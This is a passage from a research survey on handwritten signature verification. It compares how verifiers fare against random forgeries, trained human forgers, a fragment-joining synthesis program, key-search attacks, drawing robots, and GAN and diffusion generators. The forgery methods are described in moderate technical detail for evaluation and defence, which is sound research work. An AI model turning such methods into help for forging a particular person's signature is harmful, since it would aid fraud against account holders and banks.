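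A competition in 2021 therefore tested random and skilled forgeries together. *ICDAR 2021 Competition on On-Line Signature Verification* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) describes three tasks: one for stylus signatures, one for finger signatures on phones, and one that mixed the two. Each task produced a single EER covering both types of forgery. The organisers collected new signatures for the final test, including some from 119 people who used their own phones without supervision. They also used machine learning to keep only the best skilled forgeries.

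Six teams entered 12 verifiers. The winning team, from South China, trained a network to produce sequences that time warping could compare well. Its EERs were 3.33% with a stylus, 7.41% with a finger and 6.04% on the mixed task. Plain time warping, the organisers' baseline, had EERs of 13.08%, 14.92% and 14.67%.

The competition stayed open to new entries, and *SVC-onGoing* (Tolosana, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) broke the results down by type of forgery. On random forgeries alone, plain time warping beat every other verifier in all three tasks, with EERs of 1.00%, 3.30% and 2.58%. Testing only on random forgeries would therefore have selected a verifier that had come last in two of the three tasks when the test included skilled forgeries.

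Tolosana and colleagues think this suggests that deep networks struggle to detect both types of forgery at once. They attribute much of the improvement in the two leading verifiers to time warping, which both build into a network.

A combined error rate has a weakness because it depends on the mix of forgeries in the test. SigNet-F has a FAR of 3.66% for skilled forgeries and 0.02% for the others. If half the forgeries are skilled, its combined FAR is 1.84%, but if only one in ten is skilled, the same verifier has a combined FAR of 0.38%. It is probably best to fix one threshold and report a separate FAR for each type of forgery, as Hafemann and colleagues did for GPDS.

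A verifier with a low EER can still turn away many customers if a bank sets a strict threshold. The competition's winner rejected about 20% of genuine stylus signatures and more than 40% of genuine finger signatures at a threshold where it accepted only 0.1% of all forgeries.

### Does the error on random forgeries predict the error on skilled ones?

If verifiers that do well on random forgeries also reliably did well on skilled ones, a bank could test with random forgeries and would not need to collect skilled ones. Two papers from 2026 contain enough figures to check roughly whether this holds.

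In *GAFSV-Net*, Singhal and Sundaram (2026) trained seven networks for online signatures on the same data with the same objective. One was their own design, which turns pen speed, pressure change and direction into images and analyses them with networks first trained on photographs. With four reference samples, the EERs on DeepSignDB ranged from 6.01% to 14.07% for skilled forgeries and from 1.25% to 3.76% for random ones. The two error rates have a correlation of 0.86, so among these networks the error on random forgeries predicts fairly well which ones do better on skilled forgeries.

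EER on random forgeries is a poor guide to how much better one network will do than another on skilled forgeries. Two of the networks had nearly the same EER on random forgeries, 2.90% and 2.96%, but 9.42% and 7.83% on skilled ones. All seven networks had also trained on skilled forgeries, which may have limited how much their errors differed.

The result differs for a more varied group of verifiers. Li and Yang list published results on MCYT-100, a set of 100 writers, and eight of the verifiers have EERs for both random and skilled forgeries with five genuine training samples per writer. The correlation between the two EERs is only 0.12. One verifier, a network designed to learn from few examples, accounts for nearly all of the discrepancy, and without it the correlation would be 0.82. Its EER on random forgeries was 0.05%, nearly the same as the 0.04% of Li and Yang's own verifier, but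 its EER on skilled forgeries was 7.03%, compared with 0.56% for theirs.

On another collection, SVC-2004, the same few-example network instead did better on skilled forgeries, with an EER of 0.87%, than on random ones, with 1.40%. These eight results are a small sample and come from different papers with different training procedures, but they suggest that testing on random forgeries usually ranks verifiers in roughly the right order and occasionally fails to reveal a very bad one. Those occasional failures give a bank reason to test on skilled forgeries too.

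### The 2026 verifiers and training without skilled forgeries

Recent verifiers have lower error rates than SigNet-F or *DeepSign* on some tests, but their developers have mostly kept skilled forgeries in the training data.

Singhal and Sundaram use them, and they measured what happens without them. Their training starts from a triplet loss, which compares a genuine signature with another by the same writer and with a negative example. If s_pos is its similarity to the first and s_neg its similarity to the second, the loss is

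max(0, s_neg − s_pos + m)

so it disappears once the genuine pair is more similar than the other pair by a margin m. The negative example can be another person's genuine signature or a skilled forgery. Singhal and Sundaram also tried adding a uniformity term, which spreads the signatures' feature lists out so that they don't bunch together.

| Training | EER on skilled forgeries |
|---|---|
| Triplet loss with random forgeries | 11.74% |
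| The same, plus skilled forgeries | 13.85% |
| The same, plus the uniformity term | 10.37% |
| The same, plus both | 6.01% |

Skilled forgeries helped only when training also used the uniformity term, and otherwise they did harm. Singhal and Sundaram attribute the harm to how closely skilled forgeries resemble genuine signatures. In their account, training the network to separate the two made it squeeze everyone's signatures into one small region, where it could no longer tell writers apart. As with the doubled classes that Hafemann and colleagues tried, skilled forgeries were not enough without a suitable way to train on them.

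With the uniformity term in place, training on skilled forgeries of other people's signatures reduced the error by 42%. The reduction was 35% from SigNet to SigNet-F on GPDS-160, and 75% for the adaptive network that Hafemann and colleagues tested in 2019. Such training consistently helps when the test forgeries come from the same collection as the training forgeries, but how much it helps depends heavily on the verifier. Singhal and Sundaram list training on genuine signatures alone as future work.

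Zhang and colleagues' SigDiffuser first learns about handwriting by repairing damaged signatures, which requires no labels. Software crumples the image of a signature until the strokes are unrecognisable, and a diffusion model has to restore one patch of it, guided by an intact patch from elsewhere in the same signature. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tune the network on triplets that each contain a skilled forgery, so the finished verifier still depends on skilled forgeries.

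Compared with the second stage of training alone, the repair exercise lowered the verifier's EER from 6.23% to 1.85% on Bengali signatures and from 6.88% to 3.13% on Hindi ones. The tests were demanding, with one reference sample per person and one threshold for everybody. On a Persian collection, the EER was still 23.48%. All the forgeries in these tests were skilled, so the results don't show how SigDiffuser handles random ones.

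Li and Yang report lower error rates on DeepSignDB than Singhal and Sundaram do. With one threshold for all writers, their verifier's EER was 2.44% for stylus signatures and 6.10% for finger signatures. Separate thresholds for each writer lowered these to 0.76% and 3.20%. Each of the verifier's training triplets includes a forgery, but Li and Yang don't specify which type they used for DeepSignDB, so their results don't show whether a verifier needs skilled forgeries to reach these error rates.

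SynSig2Vec, an older system that Lai, Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, offers better evidence on that point. It trains on synthetic signatures from a mathematical model of hand movement, so it doesn't need skilled forgeries for training. In Li and Yang's comparison, its EER on skilled forgeries was 0.93% on MCYT-100 and 2.63% on SVC-2004, against 0.56% and 1.39% for their own verifier. *DeepSign* lists higher figures for SynSig2Vec, 1.7% and 4.6%, probably because Li and Yang allow each writer a separate threshold.

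SynSig2Vec is thus less accurate than the best recent verifier, but much more accurate than several others that Li and Yang list. The two systems differ in many ways besides their training forgeries, so the gap between them does not measure how much training on skilled forgeries improves accuracy. SynSig2Vec's results do show that a verifier can reject most skilled forgeries without training on any, provided that its training includes something closer to the target's signature than another person's name.

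## From careless impostors to trained forgers and the first synthetic handwriting

Ordinary volunteers produced most of the skilled forgeries in these datasets. In *Biometric Authentication Revisited*, Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti (2006) measured how much better talented and trained people forge handwriting, and tested a program that forges it automatically. They used handwritten passphrases instead of signatures, partly for privacy and partly because a person can replace a stolen passphrase but has only one signature.

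Fifty people produced 11,038 handwriting samples on tablet computers over two months. In the first session, each wrote five two-word passphrases, such as "crisis management" and "perfect misfit", ten times. They also wrote 65 other phrases once each, which Ballard and colleagues kept as source material for the program. About two weeks later, the same people wrote the passphrases again and forged other people's. Each made 17 forgeries from a still image and another 17 after watching a replay of the pen moving.

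The easiest forgeries in the study, which Ballard and colleagues call naive, were other people's ordinary writing of the target's passphrase. These are somewhat harder to reject than random signature forgeries, because a random forger signs his own name and so writes different letters from the target. They are closer to simple forgeries, except that the writers weren't trying to deceive the verifier. A variant used only writers whose style (cursive, block or mixed) matched the target's.

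### Choosing and training nine forgers

For the third session, Ballard and colleagues chose nine people whose earlier forgeries had fooled the verifier more often than average, three for each style of handwriting. Each forged only the style they were good at forging. The researchers explained what handwriting verifiers usually measure, and a tool let the forgers watch the target's pen movements, practise, replay their own attempts beside the original and submit the best one. The forgers were not told how the verifier had scored them. Belem de Oliveira and Guest have studied forgers who do get feedback, in *An assessment of dynamic signature forgery creation methodology and accuracy*.

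Each of the nine forged 15 samples in one to two hours. *Evaluating the Security of Handwriting Biometrics* (Ballard, Lopresti and Monrose, 2006), a companion paper on the same data, reports that the forgers averaged 14 attempts at each passphrase. One forger wrote a single passphrase 106 times before he was satisfied.

Practice made these people much better forgers. Compared with the second session, the verifier's false acceptance rate (FAR) at a fixed threshold rose by 47 percentage points for the forgers of mixed handwriting, 34 for block and 18 for cursive. Some of that rise may come from giving each forger a suitable style, so it doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

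Nine of each forger's 15 samples came from the ten people whose writing was easiest to forge, which could have exaggerated the danger. When Ballard and colleagues adjusted for this, the equal error rate (EER) for trained forgers fell only from 20.6% to 20.0%.

### A verifier that checks ranges

The verifier in this study was much simpler than a neural network. It measured 36 features of each sample, 15 of them spatial, such as the width of the writing, and 21 temporal, such as the total time taken. For each feature, it found the lowest value l′ and the highest value h′ among the user's enrolment samples, and then widened that range a little:

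l = l′ − eD and h = h′ + eD, where D = h′ − l′ + 1

The tolerance e differs between features but is the same for every user. Suppose a woman takes between 4,000 and 4,599 milliseconds to write her passphrase, and e is 0.1. Then D is 600, and the verifier allows anything between 3,940 and 4,659 milliseconds. It counts each feature outside its range as an error and accepts the sample if the number of errors does not exceed a set threshold.

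Ballard and colleagues started with 144 features and ranked them by a quality score

Q = (a − r + 1) / 2

where a is the proportion of forgeries that fell outside the range for that feature and r is the proportion of genuine samples that did. A feature that the owner always gets right and forgers always get wrong scores 1. Total writing time scored highest, at 0.87, while the width of the writing scored 0.65. The forgers behind these scores had all watched replays of the target's pen, yet they still copied shape better than timing.

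The ranking used forgeries that untrained people made after watching a replay. The designers had therefore already adapted the verifier to one type of skilled forgery before testing it on forgeries by trained people and by the program.

### How the program joined fragments

The program used concatenative synthesis, which builds a new sample by joining pieces of real recordings, as some speech synthesisers do. The attacker needs the passphrase and pen recordings of the target writing something else, perhaps from a stolen tablet. He first labels which part of each recording belongs to which letter. With the tool that Ballard and colleagues built, this took about 30 seconds for a phrase in block letters and 90 seconds for one in cursive.

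To forge "solo concert", the program searches the target's other phrases for fragments that spell it, perhaps "so" from one and "lo" from another. It chooses at random but favours longer fragments. Even so, the average length was only 1.64 letters. Ballard and colleagues made the task harder by not allowing two neighbouring fragments to come from the same phrase.

The program then lines up the fragments on a common baseline and sets them side by side:

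start of a fragment = start of the previous one + width of the previous one + usual gap

The usual gap is the median distance between those two letters among other people with the same style of handwriting. It can be negative, because some people's letters overlap.

Next the program determines whether the pen should stay on the tablet between two fragments. If 80% of similar writers join those letters, it joins them with 80% probability and smooths the connection. Cursive writers go back to dot an i or cross a t, so the program saves those strokes until the pen next leaves the tablet.

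Finally, the program fills in the timing. Each fragment keeps the speed and rhythm of the original recording. The program takes the pauses between fragments from the medians of similar writers, and uses the same group to estimate how fast the pen travels through the air.

The program needed little data. Ballard and colleagues gave it 15 of the target's 65 phrases, chosen at random but together containing every letter it needed, and 15 phrases from each similar writer. On average, a forgery used pieces from only 6.67 of the target's phrases.

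### What the verifier accepted

| Type of forgery | Source of the forgery | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Anyone's normal writing of the passphrase | 5.5% |
| Static | Untrained forgers who saw an image | 6.0% |
| Dynamic | Untrained forgers who saw a replay | 7.9% |
| Trained | Nine selected forgers, after instruction and practice | 20.6% |
| Generative | The program | 27.4% |

Ballard and colleagues conclude that testing with naive forgeries overstated the system's security "by nearly 375%". The percentage is the ratio of 20.6 to 5.5, so trained forgers produced an EER nearly four times as high as the naive test did. Testing with ordinary skilled forgers would have been almost as misleading, because forgers who had watched the target's pen raised the EER by only 2.4 points compared with people who weren't trying to forge anything. The EER rose far more between these forgers and the trained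 ones, though most signature researchers would call both groups skilled.

Ballard and colleagues give no EER for naive forgeries by strangers whose handwriting resembled the target's, but at some thresholds the verifier accepted more of these than of the static or dynamic forgeries, whose writers had studied the target. The researchers suggest that people write unnaturally when they concentrate on copying.

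The program beat the trained forgers, but it had different information. The human forgers saw the target's own passphrase and had to reproduce it by hand. The program had no sample of the passphrase but could reuse recordings of the target's other writing, so only the gaps, joins and pauses were artificial. Its flaws were therefore probably in different places from a human forger's, and this verifier was not designed to detect them. Many of its 36 features are totals or extremes for the whole phrase, which a slightly wrong join would hardly change. A verifier that measured the joins closely might have rejected many of these forgeries, but Ballard and colleagues did not test one.

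The program was also scored on every forgery it made, up to 25 for each passphrase, whereas each human forger submitted one favourite.

Ballard and colleagues removed unusual samples and excluded the least consistent writers, about 8.7% of users, leaving 79.2% of the original data. With everyone included, the verifier would probably have rejected more genuine samples, raising all the EERs.

They describe their results as independent of the system because they evaluated the handwriting itself, using features typical of the field. That claim goes too far, because a false acceptance rate always depends on both the verifier and the forgery. A range check tests each feature separately, so it can accept a sample whose values are all plausible individually but not in combination, while a neural network might detect the implausible combination.

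### A program without the target's pen movements

An attacker is more likely to find a page of someone's notes than a recording of their pen movements. In the companion paper, Ballard and colleagues therefore tested a version of the program that had only images of the target's other writing.

Four volunteers traced these images to recover the strokes and their likely order and direction. Ballard and colleagues discarded the speed of the tracing, and the program replaced it with speeds learned from other people. It slid a short window along each stroke and described the piece inside by its straightness (the direct distance between its ends divided by the length of the path), its direction, its position in the stroke and its number of turning points. It then found similar pieces of the same letter by other writers and used their typical speed.

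Ballard and colleagues tested these forgeries against 36 features of their own and 24 that Vielhauer and colleagues had proposed for an earlier handwriting verifier.

| Type of forgery | EER, 24 older features | EER, 36 selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Dynamic | 12.8% | 8.2% |
| Trained | 23.2% | 20.1% |
| Program with images only | 18.6% | 17.2% |

The program now did a little worse than the trained forgers but still far better than the untrained ones, even those who had seen a replay. Without the target's own pen movements, the error rate it caused was about ten points lower than the 27.4% in the main study. The two papers calculated their error rates slightly differently, but the figures for trained forgers, 20.6% and 20.1%, are close enough for a rough comparison.

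The table also gives a small test of whether a defence against one type of forgery helps against others. Ballard and colleagues had selected the 36 features using dynamic forgeries by untrained people. The EER fell by 36% on those forgeries, but by only 13% for trained forgers and 8% for the program. This fits the prediction that hard fakes help most against fakes from the same source. The 36% probably overstates the improvement somewhat, since the selection and the test used the same dynamic forgeries.

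The program succeeded easily against some people and hardly at all against others. Ballard and colleagues suspect that people who write at near-average speeds are the most vulnerable, because the program supplies average speeds.

They also caution that their conclusions don't directly apply to signatures, which are more stylised than ordinary handwriting. A signature may be a flourish that appears nowhere else in the target's writing, so the program would have no fragments to join. But signatures are often visible on documents, so an attacker may not need to assemble one from other writing.

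### Repeated guesses

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness of Generative Attacks on an Online Handwriting Biometric*, Lopresti and Raim (2005) attacked the verifier with 24 features using a program that could keep guessing. The verifier turned each handwriting sample into 24 whole numbers, which could serve as a secret key to protect the files on a portable device. Someone who stole the device could try any number of keys and would know when one was right.

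Lopresti and Raim themselves were the only writers. They wrote four passphrases 20 or more times, for a total of 154 samples. In an ordinary test, the verifier rejected 5% of genuine samples and accepted no impostors, whether they wrote a different phrase or the correct one.

They then joined letters from the target's other writing, without smoothing or rescaling them, and 5% of these forgeries produced exactly the right numbers. For the rest, a program started from the forgery's 24 numbers and tried small changes, then larger ones. It could check 540,000 combinations a second, or about 32 million in the minute allowed. The search raised the success rate to 49%, and successful searches took about five seconds on average.

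The search worked only because the forgeries were already close. On average, 5.9 of their 24 numbers were wrong, compared with 18.6 when another person wrote the passphrase and 20.1 when the target wrote something else. Starting from either of those, the program never found the key within a minute. The 49% comes from only two writers, so it is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against other people. Still, the attack exposed a weakness that did not appear in the tests with human impostors, where the score was perfect.

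A bank can block an account after a few failed signatures, so an attacker could not search this way at the counter. The result matters more for systems where an attacker can test guesses privately.

### Are two categories of forgery enough?

In *Robustness of Signature Verification Systems to Imitators with Increasing Skills* (2009), Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and colleagues returned to real signatures and divided skilled forgery into four levels. They used 3,724 signatures, genuine and forged, from a dataset covering 133 people.

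At level 1, the forger saw an image of the signature once and then copied it. At level 2, he also practised on paper for a minute. At level 3, he watched the signature being written three times before his minute of practice, and at level 4 he could watch it as often as he liked.

An online verifier had a higher EER at each successive level, while two offline verifiers got clearly worse only at level 4. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues infer that the forgers mostly got better at imitating the movement of the pen. The same three forgers forged each person's signature at all four levels, one level per session over four months, so some of the increase may come from repetition rather than from what they were shown.

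Enrolment quality mattered as well as the forger's skill. When the online verifier had 12 reference samples from three sessions instead of four from one session, its EER fell by 59% to 69%, depending on the level, and it did about equally well at levels 2, 3 and 4. Much of that gain came from taking four samples over three sessions instead of one, which captures more of a person's natural variation. A lower EER may not mean fewer accepted forgeries at a fixed boundary, however. With more references, SigNet had a lower EER on the PUC-PR signatures but accepted more forgeries at a fixed boundary.

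More information doesn't always help a forger so steadily. Sanchez-Reillo also tested forgers with different amounts of knowledge and reported, in a presentation published by NIST, that seeing the pen's movements improved forgeries less than expected. Forgers did particularly well with carbon copies and with a single still image.

Forgeries made under the same conditions also vary greatly in quality. *A white-box analysis on the writer-independent dichotomy transformation applied to offline handwritten* (2020) examined the GPDS forgeries by their differences from a reference signature. In its examples, the poor forgeries looked much like random ones, while the good ones looked like genuine signatures. The average FAR for skilled forgeries therefore depends heavily on how many bad forgers took part.

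*On measuring forgery quality in online signatures* describes a numerical score for the quality of individual forgeries and tests it on static, dynamic and professional ones. Such a score could show whether a verifier's errors are concentrated among the best forgeries, which is hidden when all forgeries are grouped in a single category.

Galbally, Gomez-Barrero and Ross (2017), in *Accuracy Evaluation of Handwritten Signature Verification*, questioned the division into random and skilled forgeries for a different reason. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain that, under this proposal, a random impostor is part of the verifier's normal operation, called the bona fide scenario, while a skilled forger is carrying out a presentation attack. One error rate then measures how well the verifier tells people apart, and the other measures how well it withstands an attack.

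This keeps two categories, but treating forgery as an attack lets a developer add a separate forgery detector in front of the ordinary verifier. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues report that *Improving Presentation Attack Detection in Dynamic Handwritten Signature Biometrics* (Sanchez Reillo, Quiros Sandoval and colleagues, 2017) tested such a detector on 11 levels of attack. The detector used simple features, such as the number of strokes and the signing time, and reduced the EER from nearly 20% to below 3%.

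Such a detector may not work as well against software. The verifier that Ballard and colleagues tested also measured the number of strokes and the total writing time, and their program still did better than any group of human forgers. A person who copies a signature often gets the timing wrong, but a program that reuses the target's recorded strokes takes much of its timing from them. Neural generators can produce a whole signature without joining fragments, so they may not leave faulty joins.

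Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also point to security standards that rate an attack by the time, effort, expertise and information it requires. This suits human forgers better than two categories do, because it distinguishes someone who practised for a minute from someone who trained for two hours. Software complicates the rating, since someone with no skill at handwriting can run a program that experts wrote. In the attack with recorded pen movements, the main effort was obtaining and labelling 15 of the target's phrases, after which the program could produce as many forgeries as the attacker wanted.

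## Signatures forged by neural networks

The handwriting program that Ballard and colleagues tested in 2006 rearranged strokes the target had written. A neural generator draws the whole image itself, so its mistakes may differ from those of a human forger or from badly joined strokes. In work first published in 2023, Ngo, Kumar and Cao measured how often signature verifiers accept neurally generated images. They also tested the verifiers on random black and white pixels.

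### Two generators and a control

Ngo and colleagues used CEDAR, which has 24 genuine signatures and 24 forgeries for each of 55 people, and BHSig260, a collection of Bengali and Hindi signatures. With each of three network architectures, they trained a separate classifier for each person on that person's genuine signatures and skilled forgeries of them. Training on forgeries of each person's signature gave these verifiers an advantage that a bank's would rarely have. Even SigNet-F was not trained on forgeries of the signatures of the people it verified.

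One of the two generators was a conditional GAN, in which the generator G and the discriminator D both receive a label c, such as a person's identity, along with their usual input. D estimates the probability that an image with that label came from the training data, and G(z, c) is the image that G makes from random numbers z. For a training image x, the discriminator learns to minimise

−log D(x, c) − log(1 − D(G(z, c), c))

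which is small when it gives the training image a high probability and the generated one a low probability. The generator learns to raise the probability that the discriminator gives to its images. If training worked perfectly, the generated images would be indistinguishable from the training data.

The other generator was a variational autoencoder. Its encoder gives each number in an image's compressed code a mean μ and a variance σ². The loss, which also measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the image, is

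reconstruction error + sum of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The second term is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. It keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so the decoder can turn random draws from that curve into plausible images. The compression loses fine detail, which tends to make the output blurry.

Neither loss involves the verifier. Ngo and colleagues also fed both generators human forgeries rather than genuine signatures, so a perfect generator would only have produced more human forgeries, nearly all of which the verifiers already rejected.

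| Input | False acceptance rate (FAR) |
|---|---|
| Skilled forgeries by people | 0% to 5.47% |
| Random black and white pixels | about 30% on average |
| GAN output | about 30% on average |
| Autoencoder output, CEDAR | 19% to 25% |

The verifiers accepted the GAN's forgeries about as often as they accepted random pixels, so its apparently large advantage over human forgers is no evidence that it had learned to imitate anyone's signature.

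Each classifier had to label every image as genuine or forged. Its answer for random pixels depended on how it extended a boundary learned from real handwriting, as with the meaningless input in the two-feature example. A network probably also represents images of random pixels similarly, so an average acceptance rate of 30% may mean that some people's classifiers accepted nearly all of them and others almost none. In that case, an attacker would get in immediately as some customers but never as others.

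### Why poorer copies were accepted more often

Ngo and colleagues measured how closely each generated image matched its source using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. The verifiers were more likely to accept images that resembled their sources less, with a correlation of −0.86 between SSIM and the FAR, although one would expect better copies to fool a verifier more often.

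This makes sense because the sources were human forgeries. A faithful copy keeps the flaws that the classifier was trained to detect, so the classifier rejects it. A poor copy loses those flaws along with the source's other features, and so resembles neither the genuine signatures nor the forgeries in the training data.

Most of a signature image is blank paper, so SSIM depends heavily on the background. The images with the lowest scores probably had stray marks where the paper should be white, and images with such marks are the most like random pixels.

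Much of the increase in false acceptances therefore comes from verifiers failing on unfamiliar input rather than from superhuman imitation. This is still a weakness in an automated system, especially if an attacker can inject a file directly. But a clerk would probably see at a glance that the image wasn't a signature, whereas a glance wouldn't expose a good human forgery.

### Copies by robots

*Robotic and Generative Adversarial Attacks in Offline Writer-independent Signature Verification* (Bird, 2022) compared a GAN with two cheap drawing robots. The verifier was a convolutional network that labelled each CEDAR image as genuine or forged without comparing it with a reference sample. It was right 87.12% of the time, and its precision and recall imply that it accepted either 11% or 15% of human forgeries, depending on which class Bird counted as positive. Either rate is much worse than those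 of the verifiers in the study by Ngo and colleagues. Bird had converted the images to pure black and white, which would have removed the difference in background between CEDAR's genuine signatures and its forgeries.

Software traced the centre line of a scanned genuine signature and converted it into movement instructions for a robot. The robot then wrote the signature on paper with a pen, and Bird scanned the result. The GAN's label was only "genuine" or "forged", so it learned what genuine signatures look like in general and did not imitate any one person's.

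| Forger | Accepted at first | Accepted after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| iDraw 2.0 plotter | 8 of 25 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Line-us robotic arm | 6 of 25 (24%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| GAN | 297 of 1,000 (29.7%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

The GAN's result is close to the average that Ngo and colleagues found, and its images have a similar weakness. An occasional letter is recognisable, but Bird describes most of the output as "generalised clouds of pixels". Bird did not test random pixels, so the study can't show how much of the 29.7% came from resemblance to handwriting.

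The robots are a better test of imitation because they copied the shape of real signatures, but with only 25 attempts each, the results are imprecise. Eight successes in 25 are consistent with a true success rate of about 15% to 54%. For the Line-us arm, the range is about 9% to 45%, so the arm may have done no better than a human forger.

The robots' frequent failures are perhaps more telling. The verifier accepted at least 85% of genuine signatures, so near-perfect copies should have been accepted about as often. The robots must have left signs of their own. Bird noticed that both robots lost small squiggles and that the plotter's lines crossed differently from the originals. Bird concludes in the abstract of the journal version, *Writer-independent signature verification; Evaluation of robotic and generative adversarial attacks* (2023), that human and robotic forgers behave differently,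 so a verifier trained only on human forgeries is vulnerable to attack by robots.

### A generator that verifiers nearly always accepted

The strongest results for a neural forger come from *Block Induced Signature Generative Adversarial Network (BISGAN)* (Amjad, Goeller and colleagues, 2024). BISGAN is based on CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two sets of images without matched pairs. One generator turns forgeries into images resembling genuine signatures, and another does the reverse. Training penalises any difference between an image and the version produced by translating it to the other set and back, which discourages the generators from discarding the original signature. BISGAN adds layers that detect features at several scales and attention layers that emphasise the most informative parts of the image.

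They also tried using forgeries rather than genuine signatures as the network's main training set. They reasoned that different forgers make different mistakes when copying the same signature, so what the forgeries have in common should be close to the original.

The forgeries targeted four verifiers, including SigNet-F, trained on CEDAR and on images from two collections of online signatures, DeepSignDB and the 2021 competition. The verifiers' accuracy on human signatures ranged from 88.7% to 99.2%. The table gives the lowest and highest acceptance rates across all verifiers and collections for BISGAN and some of the generators compared with it.

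| Generator | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 17.5% to 33.75% |
| Plain CycleGAN | 35% to 48.75% |
| CycleGAN that tracks pen strokes | 58.75% to 77.5% |
| BISGAN, usual training | 88.75% to 98.75% |
| BISGAN, learning mainly from forgeries | 91.25% to 100% |

These rates are too high to resemble the failures on random pixels. They also rise steadily as the design is adapted to signatures, which suggests that BISGAN learned something relevant. In principle, it could take a human forgery and remove the flaws that give it away.

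The size of the effect is much less certain. Amjad and colleagues describe testing ten forgeries from each generator and explain a rate of 60% as six images out of ten. But they also report a rate of 96.25%, which ten images can't produce, so it's unclear how many decisions each rate is based on. They also didn't test random pixels.

Amjad and colleagues designed a score for the quality of a forgery, based on its statistical distance from the genuine signatures and from the human forgeries. Across the seven generators they scored, closeness to the genuine signatures had a correlation of 0.96 with SigNet-F's acceptance rate on CEDAR. Ngo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.86, but they measured similarity to a forgery instead of closeness to genuine signatures. In both studies, verifiers accepted more of the images that were less like known forgeries.

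The score can't show whether BISGAN's images were good imitations. Its two distances always add up to 1, so an image far from the forgeries counts as close to the genuine signatures, even if it resembles neither. Each generator's score also comes from a single image.

BISGAN may also have learned differences between the two sets of images that have nothing to do with handwriting, such as the shade of the background in CEDAR. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rates were just as high on DeepSignDB and the competition signatures, which came from recordings of pen movements rather than scanned paper. BISGAN and the verifiers also learned from the same collections, so BISGAN's discriminator, which judges what looks genuine, may have approximated the verifiers. BISGAN would then have some of the advantages of an attacker who can use the verifier's own scores.

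*Janus-Faced Handwritten Signature Attack* (2024) provides further evidence that software can beat human forgers by close imitation. Giazitzis, Diaz and colleagues attacked SigmML, a writer-independent verifier, with synthetic duplicates of signatures. A quality check adjusted the duplicates to how much each person's signature naturally varies. Across Western, Devanagari and Bengali scripts, the duplicates degraded the verifier's performance more than twice as much as skilled forgeries did. Unlike a GAN that starts from random numbers, a duplicator starts from a signature, so the verifier is less likely to have failed because the input was unfamiliar.

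### Retraining on generated signatures

A bank could generate as many fakes as it likes and add them to the training data, labelled as forgeries. Ngo and colleagues tried this with random pixels and with the output of each generator. The results below are from their chart, because their text misdescribes some of them.

| Added to the training data | Later result |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | GAN output still accepted 7% to 20% of the time |
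| Output of one generator | The other generator's output accepted less than 1% of the time |
| Any of the three | Acceptance of human forgeries barely changed |

Retraining the verifiers on random pixels helped against the GAN but did not solve the problem. If the verifiers had been treating the GAN's images as noise, learning to reject noise should have been enough. The images must therefore have had some structure that random pixels lack, perhaps something like pen strokes, though they were not necessarily good imitations. So a developer can't rely on random noise to stand in for every unfamiliar input.

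More surprisingly, a verifier trained on either generator's output rejected almost all of the other's, even though the two generators have different designs and losses. This fits the prediction that training on one fake helps against others with the same flaw. Both generators worked from the same human forgeries, and both probably left similar traces, such as soft grey edges where a pen would leave a sharp line. The result is encouraging for defenders, but both generators were crude, and one that draws cleaner lines might not leave those traces.

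The verifiers seem to have learned nothing more about how people forge from retraining on the generators' output, which is another limit of the method. They had little room to improve, though, because they had already trained on skilled forgeries and rarely accepted them.

Bird's fine-tuning was much lighter, a single pass through the data with 25 new examples from each robot and from the GAN. The GAN's success rate fell from 29.7% to 5%. The improvements against the robots rest on very few signatures, and the Line-us arm's successes fell only from six to three. Bird does not report how the verifier performed on genuine signatures afterwards, so it may simply have become stricter, which would make it accept fewer fakes but also reject more genuine signatures.

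Amjad and colleagues claim that adding BISGAN's signatures to a verifier's training data makes the verifier more prone to breaches. These experiments found the opposite, and Amjad and colleagues report no experiment to support their claim. It might be true if a developer labelled the signatures as genuine to enlarge a small dataset, but there is no obvious reason it would be true if the signatures were labelled as forgeries.

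A developer could instead put a detector of synthetic signatures in front of the verifier, without changing the verifier itself. *Deepfakes Signatures Detection in the Handcrafted Features Space* (Hamadene, Ouahabi and Hadid, 2023) reports a detector that distinguished synthetic signatures from real ones 98.67% of the time on CEDAR and 94.05% on GPDS-300. The synthetic signatures came from one existing collection, so these rates don't show how well the detector would do against a new generator.

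Generated negative examples can help a verifier detect human forgeries when it has no skilled forgeries to train on. De Moura and colleagues summarised the features of genuine signatures as prototypes that don't identify any individual, and generated negative examples from these prototypes. Verifiers trained on these examples detected skilled forgeries better than verifiers trained on random signatures from other people. The method was designed to produce more informative negatives rather than convincing fakes, which may explain why it helped against human forgers when the output of a GAN did not.

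### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for much image generation, and they can now copy a person's handwriting from a one-word sample. Yet no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used one to forge particular people's signatures and measured how often a verifier accepts the forgeries. Signatures from the diffusion model in the BISGAN comparison were accepted at most 33.75% of the time, but that model was a general-purpose baseline from 2024, so the result is probably a poor guide to what a purpose-built one could do.

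Such models exist, but their makers built them for other purposes. *Handwritten Signature Generation Using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models with Auxiliary Classification Processes* (2024) describes one trained on CEDAR's genuine signatures. During training, software gradually buries each signature in noise over 1,000 steps. If x is the image before a step, the image after it is

√(1 − β) × x + √β × random noise

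where β sets how much noise the step adds. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image, the step number and the identity of the signer. To make a new signature for that person, the model starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step.

The second part of the training loss comes from a classifier already trained to tell genuine signatures from forgeries. This part penalises the model when its finished images look forged to the classifier, so the model learns to satisfy something very like a verifier. An attacker would want such a model, but its purpose was to provide extra genuine-looking signatures for training verifiers. Adding them raised one verifier's accuracy by a negligible 0.061 percentage points, to 94.87%.

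The generated signatures had an average SSIM of 0.98 with real ones, but this is weaker evidence of imitation than the high score suggests. *AuthSig* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 14% of a signature image contains ink, so two images can score well largely because their blank areas match.

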